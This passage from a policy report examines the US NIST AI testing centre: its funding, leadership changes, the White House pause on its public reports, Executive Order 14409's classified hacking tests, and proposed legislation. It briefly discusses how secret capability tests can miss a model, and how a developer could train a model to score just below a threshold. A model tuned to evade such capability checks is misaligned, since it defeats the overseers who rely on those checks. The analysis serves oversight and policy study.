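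Researchers who want NIST to address this can respond to the outline for the testing standard, which invites suggestions about what testing requires and gives the availability of data as an example. They could submit Casper and colleagues' case against relying on black-box audits and the access levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues. A modest first request would be for every evaluation report to include a standard statement of the version tested, the time allowed and whether the evaluator could fine-tune the model or see its internals. This would not require developers to open their systems, but it would show readers what the evaluator had to work with.

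### Do such documents change practice?

There is some evidence that AI 800-2 has influenced other guides. NIST (2026) said in February that the points agreed by the international network of government testers reflected its draft. In July NAAIMES published a guide that explicitly builds on AI 800-2. It uses NIST's principles of comparability, external validity and cost control, and refers readers to the draft for more on choosing benchmarks. NIST's ideas reached an international document within about six months, while AI 800-2 was still a draft. But NIST's centre belongs to the network and helped shape the agreement, so NIST was partly influencing itself. There is also no evidence here that evaluators have changed how they work.

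In her report for NIST, Lane found no formal or shared method for measuring whether standards achieve goals such as innovation and trust. She proposes tracing the steps from the resources that go into a standard, through the document and its use, to its intended benefits. To show that a standard caused a change, researchers would need measurements from before it appeared and a comparison group that it didn't affect.

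A small study could estimate the effect of AI 800-2 by comparing papers on language models, which the guide covers, with papers on image models, which it doesn't. In the survey by Bean and colleagues, 16% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Suppose a later survey finds that the figure for language models has risen to 40%, while the figure for image models has risen from 20% to 35% over the same period. That is a rise of 24 points for language models and 15 for image models, so the guide may account for the other 9 points. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved equally, and that people who test image models haven't also read the guide.

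If the study found no effect, the next step would be to ask evaluators why. Lane points out that people may ignore a standard because they have never heard of it or because it doesn't suit their work. Better publicity can fix the first problem, but fixing the second requires asking the people who wrote the standard what it was supposed to achieve.

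## What limits NIST as a coordinator?

NIST needs staff to produce its drafts and agreements, which work only if developers and evaluators want to cooperate. In 2026 its testing centre was short of money, lost two directors and had to pause some of its public reports. It also cannot make a developer show it anything.

### Money and staff

The centre gets $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the year's funding closer to $15 million, because it also counted half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. Even when the loan is included, the British institute had almost six times as much money as the centre and more than three times as many staff.

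Testing agents can use up such a budget quickly. If one attempt at a task costs $200 in tokens, attempting 500 tasks five times each costs $500,000. That is 5% of $10 million for a single model, not including the cost of having people read the transcripts.

Transformer points out that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the American centre. The centre may still have found some, since it shares its results with developers confidentially.

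A coordinator can make up for part of this by getting others to do the work. Scale AI, for example, supplied the capacity to build the DualChem benchmark. The centre's own staff also have a reputation as some of the best technical experts in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. But partners choose what to offer, sometimes for commercial reasons, and NIST staff still have to check their benchmarks, negotiate the agreements and read several hundred comments on a draft.

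The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, also became the centre's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but there was still none in early November.

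Frequent changes of director are a problem for anyone planning to work with NIST on a standard, because standards take years and a new director may drop a project or want different partners. NIST kept issuing drafts throughout these changes, though, so outsiders can still take part in its public work while the post is empty.

### How close should the centre be to the White House?

In October The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary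 Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

According to a November Associated Press article, two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that officials could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry, or let politics influence decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Suppose the centre finds a serious weakness in an American company's model a week before the President is due to praise that company. Staff who report to the White House may find it harder to publish the result, even if nobody tells them to keep quiet.

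Others argue that closer ties to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June support this view. On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and to keep foreign nationals from using them, and the company disabled access to both (Global Government Forum, *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*, 2026). The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer concludes that its evaluations had little influence on the decision.

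Being closer to the White House might have helped the centre's evidence reach the people making that decision. But those people were competing with each other. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross wasn't acting urgently enough. A testing centre attached to one side of such a dispute could lose influence when that side loses.

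Keeping the centre inside Commerce doesn't guarantee independence either, since the White House removed Burns while the centre was in Commerce. Publishing its methods and results would do more to reassure outsiders, because they could check the work themselves, as they already can with the centre's assessments of Chinese open-weight models.

### What stopped and what didn't

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* gives the reported reason as growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre would continue to test models and share the results inside the government.

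The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The record since June is more mixed:

| Date in 2026 | What NIST or its centre issued |
|---|---|
| After 16 June | Assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 |
| July | Joint assessment with UK AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 |
| August | Draft of the TEVV-Athlon framework |
| 17 September | Assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 |
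| Autumn | Key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation |
| November | Draft guide to uplift studies |

The August draft came from NIST but isn't in NIST's list of the centre's news. The list does include the other items, so the centre has continued to publish guidance and test results. But it has publicly assessed only Chinese models since June. Either the pause never applied to those models or officials made exceptions for them.

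Even the centre's assessments of Chinese models may now be incomplete. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the centre to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and to publish the results as appropriate. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports that the latest evaluations no longer include this information. He asked whether the centre would test for it in future.

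Republican Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina objected too, in a June letter to Cairncross and Kratsios (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He accepted that national security agencies should have a role in testing, but asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help future researchers, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

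Outside researchers can therefore still comment on NIST's methods, but they can't see the results when the centre uses those methods on the strongest American models. They have to rely on other sources for such results. For instance, the public learned from the British institute that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-protected simulated network.

### Developers decide what the centre sees

A developer can refuse to sign an agreement with the centre, sign one but offer a model late, or ignore the results. According to Transformer, nobody at an AI company or elsewhere in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to the centre. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why.

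One good reason to keep testing voluntary is that a company may show more to a partner that helps it fix its safeguards than to a regulator that could punish it. Developers have given the centre's testers early models and permission to attack them. But voluntary testing reveals least about the companies that don't want to be tested, and those may have the most to hide.

The order to Anthropic also showed that the government can force a company to restrict a model, although the centre has no such power. Developers may become more willing to cooperate in the hope of avoiding an order, but they may also become reluctant to show the government a model that is very good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress could examine how actions like this order affect companies' compliance with the voluntary system.

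### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the executive order behind the pause on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the main responsibility for testing models' hacking abilities to the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks. They had 60 days to design the tests and a voluntary framework for using them. NIST's director was one of several officials they had to consult.

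Suppose a developer is finishing a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Under the order, the process would work roughly like this:

1. The developer asks the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The agencies measure its hacking ability with classified benchmarks.
3. The NSA's director decides whether the model has reached the threshold, after consulting Cairncross, the President's science adviser, CISA's director and, if appropriate, other defence officials.
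4. If it has, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include companies that run critical infrastructure, which could use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before criminals get it.

The developer can decline to take part, and the order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence. The order allows at most 30 days for the government's review, while an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90. The 30-day maximum is slightly longer than the 20 business days in the European Code of Practice, but the actual review could be shorter. The order also doesn't specify whether government testers can fine-tune the model, see its internals or switch off its filters, so their access could vary widely.

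Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The centre has a role in the resulting system, according to Reuters, but the order gives the NSA's director the final decision on each model.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agencies completed the framework by the August deadline. The White House had still not released it as of 10 September, according to CBS News. That month, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, the administration reached an agreement about documents with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

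### Can secret tests be trusted?

The case for keeping test questions secret is strong. A realistic hacking test may contain security flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing the questions risks contamination. A company that knew the exact threshold might train its model to score just below it. Criminals could also use detailed results to choose which model to steal or misuse. These are reasons to limit what the government publishes, even if the officials running the tests are honest.

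But outside researchers can't correct a test they can't see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside experts can catch mistakes. Ordinary evaluations have had such mistakes too, including marking errors in τ-bench and a setup error in Zero Energy.

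A secret test could give the wrong result even if no one cheats. Suppose a model counts as covered if it solves at least 60% of 40 hacking tasks, or 24 of them. If its true success rate is 65%, its score has a standard error of 7.5 percentage points. The model then has about a one in five chance of solving fewer than 24 tasks, in which case the government would miss it. With 400 tasks, the chance of missing it falls to about 2%. An outside statistician could point this out from the number of tasks and the passing rule, without reading any of the questions.

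There is less reason to keep the framework's general rules secret. A criminal would gain little from knowing how long reviews last, what kinds of access developers offer or how they can dispute a decision. Researchers and smaller developers need that information to judge the system or prepare for it. The Congressional Research Service adds that gathering sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers, so keeping information from the public doesn't remove all the danger.

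### Outside assessors and public criteria

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Department of Defense to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a national security centre at MITRE, do research under long-term government contracts. Their staff could examine the classified tests in secure facilities, but government agencies would still make the final decision. Because their contracts restrict outside work, the centres don't depend on money from AI developers.

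This would let a second group of experts review the NSA's work while keeping the questions secret. The extra step would take time and money, but the Federation thinks this is manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. A harder problem is that the NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which sponsors the assessors, so they would be much less independent of the government than of the developers.

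The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. At present, if one electricity company gets early access to a model and another doesn't, the second has no public standard it could use to challenge the decision. Published criteria based on what an organisation does would provide one. Writing them would suit NIST, which already produces public guidance. NIST wouldn't have to reveal any test questions, but the criteria wouldn't help anyone check the tests themselves.

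### Licensed private auditors

A draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have the centre license private auditors, known as independent verification organisations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to hire at least one, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The auditors would assess whether a company is doing enough to prevent catastrophes such as biological attacks or loss of control over an AI system. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents to the centre's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

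This proposal would do the most to address the centre's lack of power, because a large developer could no longer avoid having an auditor. It would also spread the work beyond the centre's small staff. The sponsors argue that private organisations can adapt faster than a federal regulator (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, 2026).

However, the company being audited would hire its own auditor and might look for a lenient one. The centre would have to notice this and be willing to withdraw the auditor's licence, which would take money, legal staff and protection from political pressure. According to Transformer, the draft authorises $100 million for the centre and moves it out of NIST, but doesn't require companies to follow their auditors' recommendations. Developers might also become less open with the centre once it could act against their auditors.

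Industry, civil society and labour groups have opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Much of the dispute is about a provision that would override state laws. Transformer judged in July that this had all but ended the bill's chances in the current Congress, though its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

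### A centre established by law

U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a shorter bill introduced on 18 June, would write the centre into law. The House Science Committee approved it later that month by 29 votes to 0. The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

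A future administration would then find it harder to abolish the centre, which might help it recruit staff and plan long projects. But a law like this wouldn't require developers to submit their models, and $20 million is only about a quarter of what the British institute gets. Some lawmakers wanted to authorise more, but a House rule capped the amount.

After Congress authorises money, it also has to provide it through separate spending bills. It hadn't finished those for 2027 when the financial year began in October. A temporary measure moved the deadline to 11 December, according to COSSA's *Issue 19 (October 6)* (2026).

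The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and national security experience. They worry that the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety testing. Moving the centre might reduce that conflict, but it would separate the people who test advanced models from colleagues who know how to turn a testing method into an international standard.

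White House officials imposed the pause on public reports and could lift it without a new law or more money. They could still keep the most dangerous details secret.
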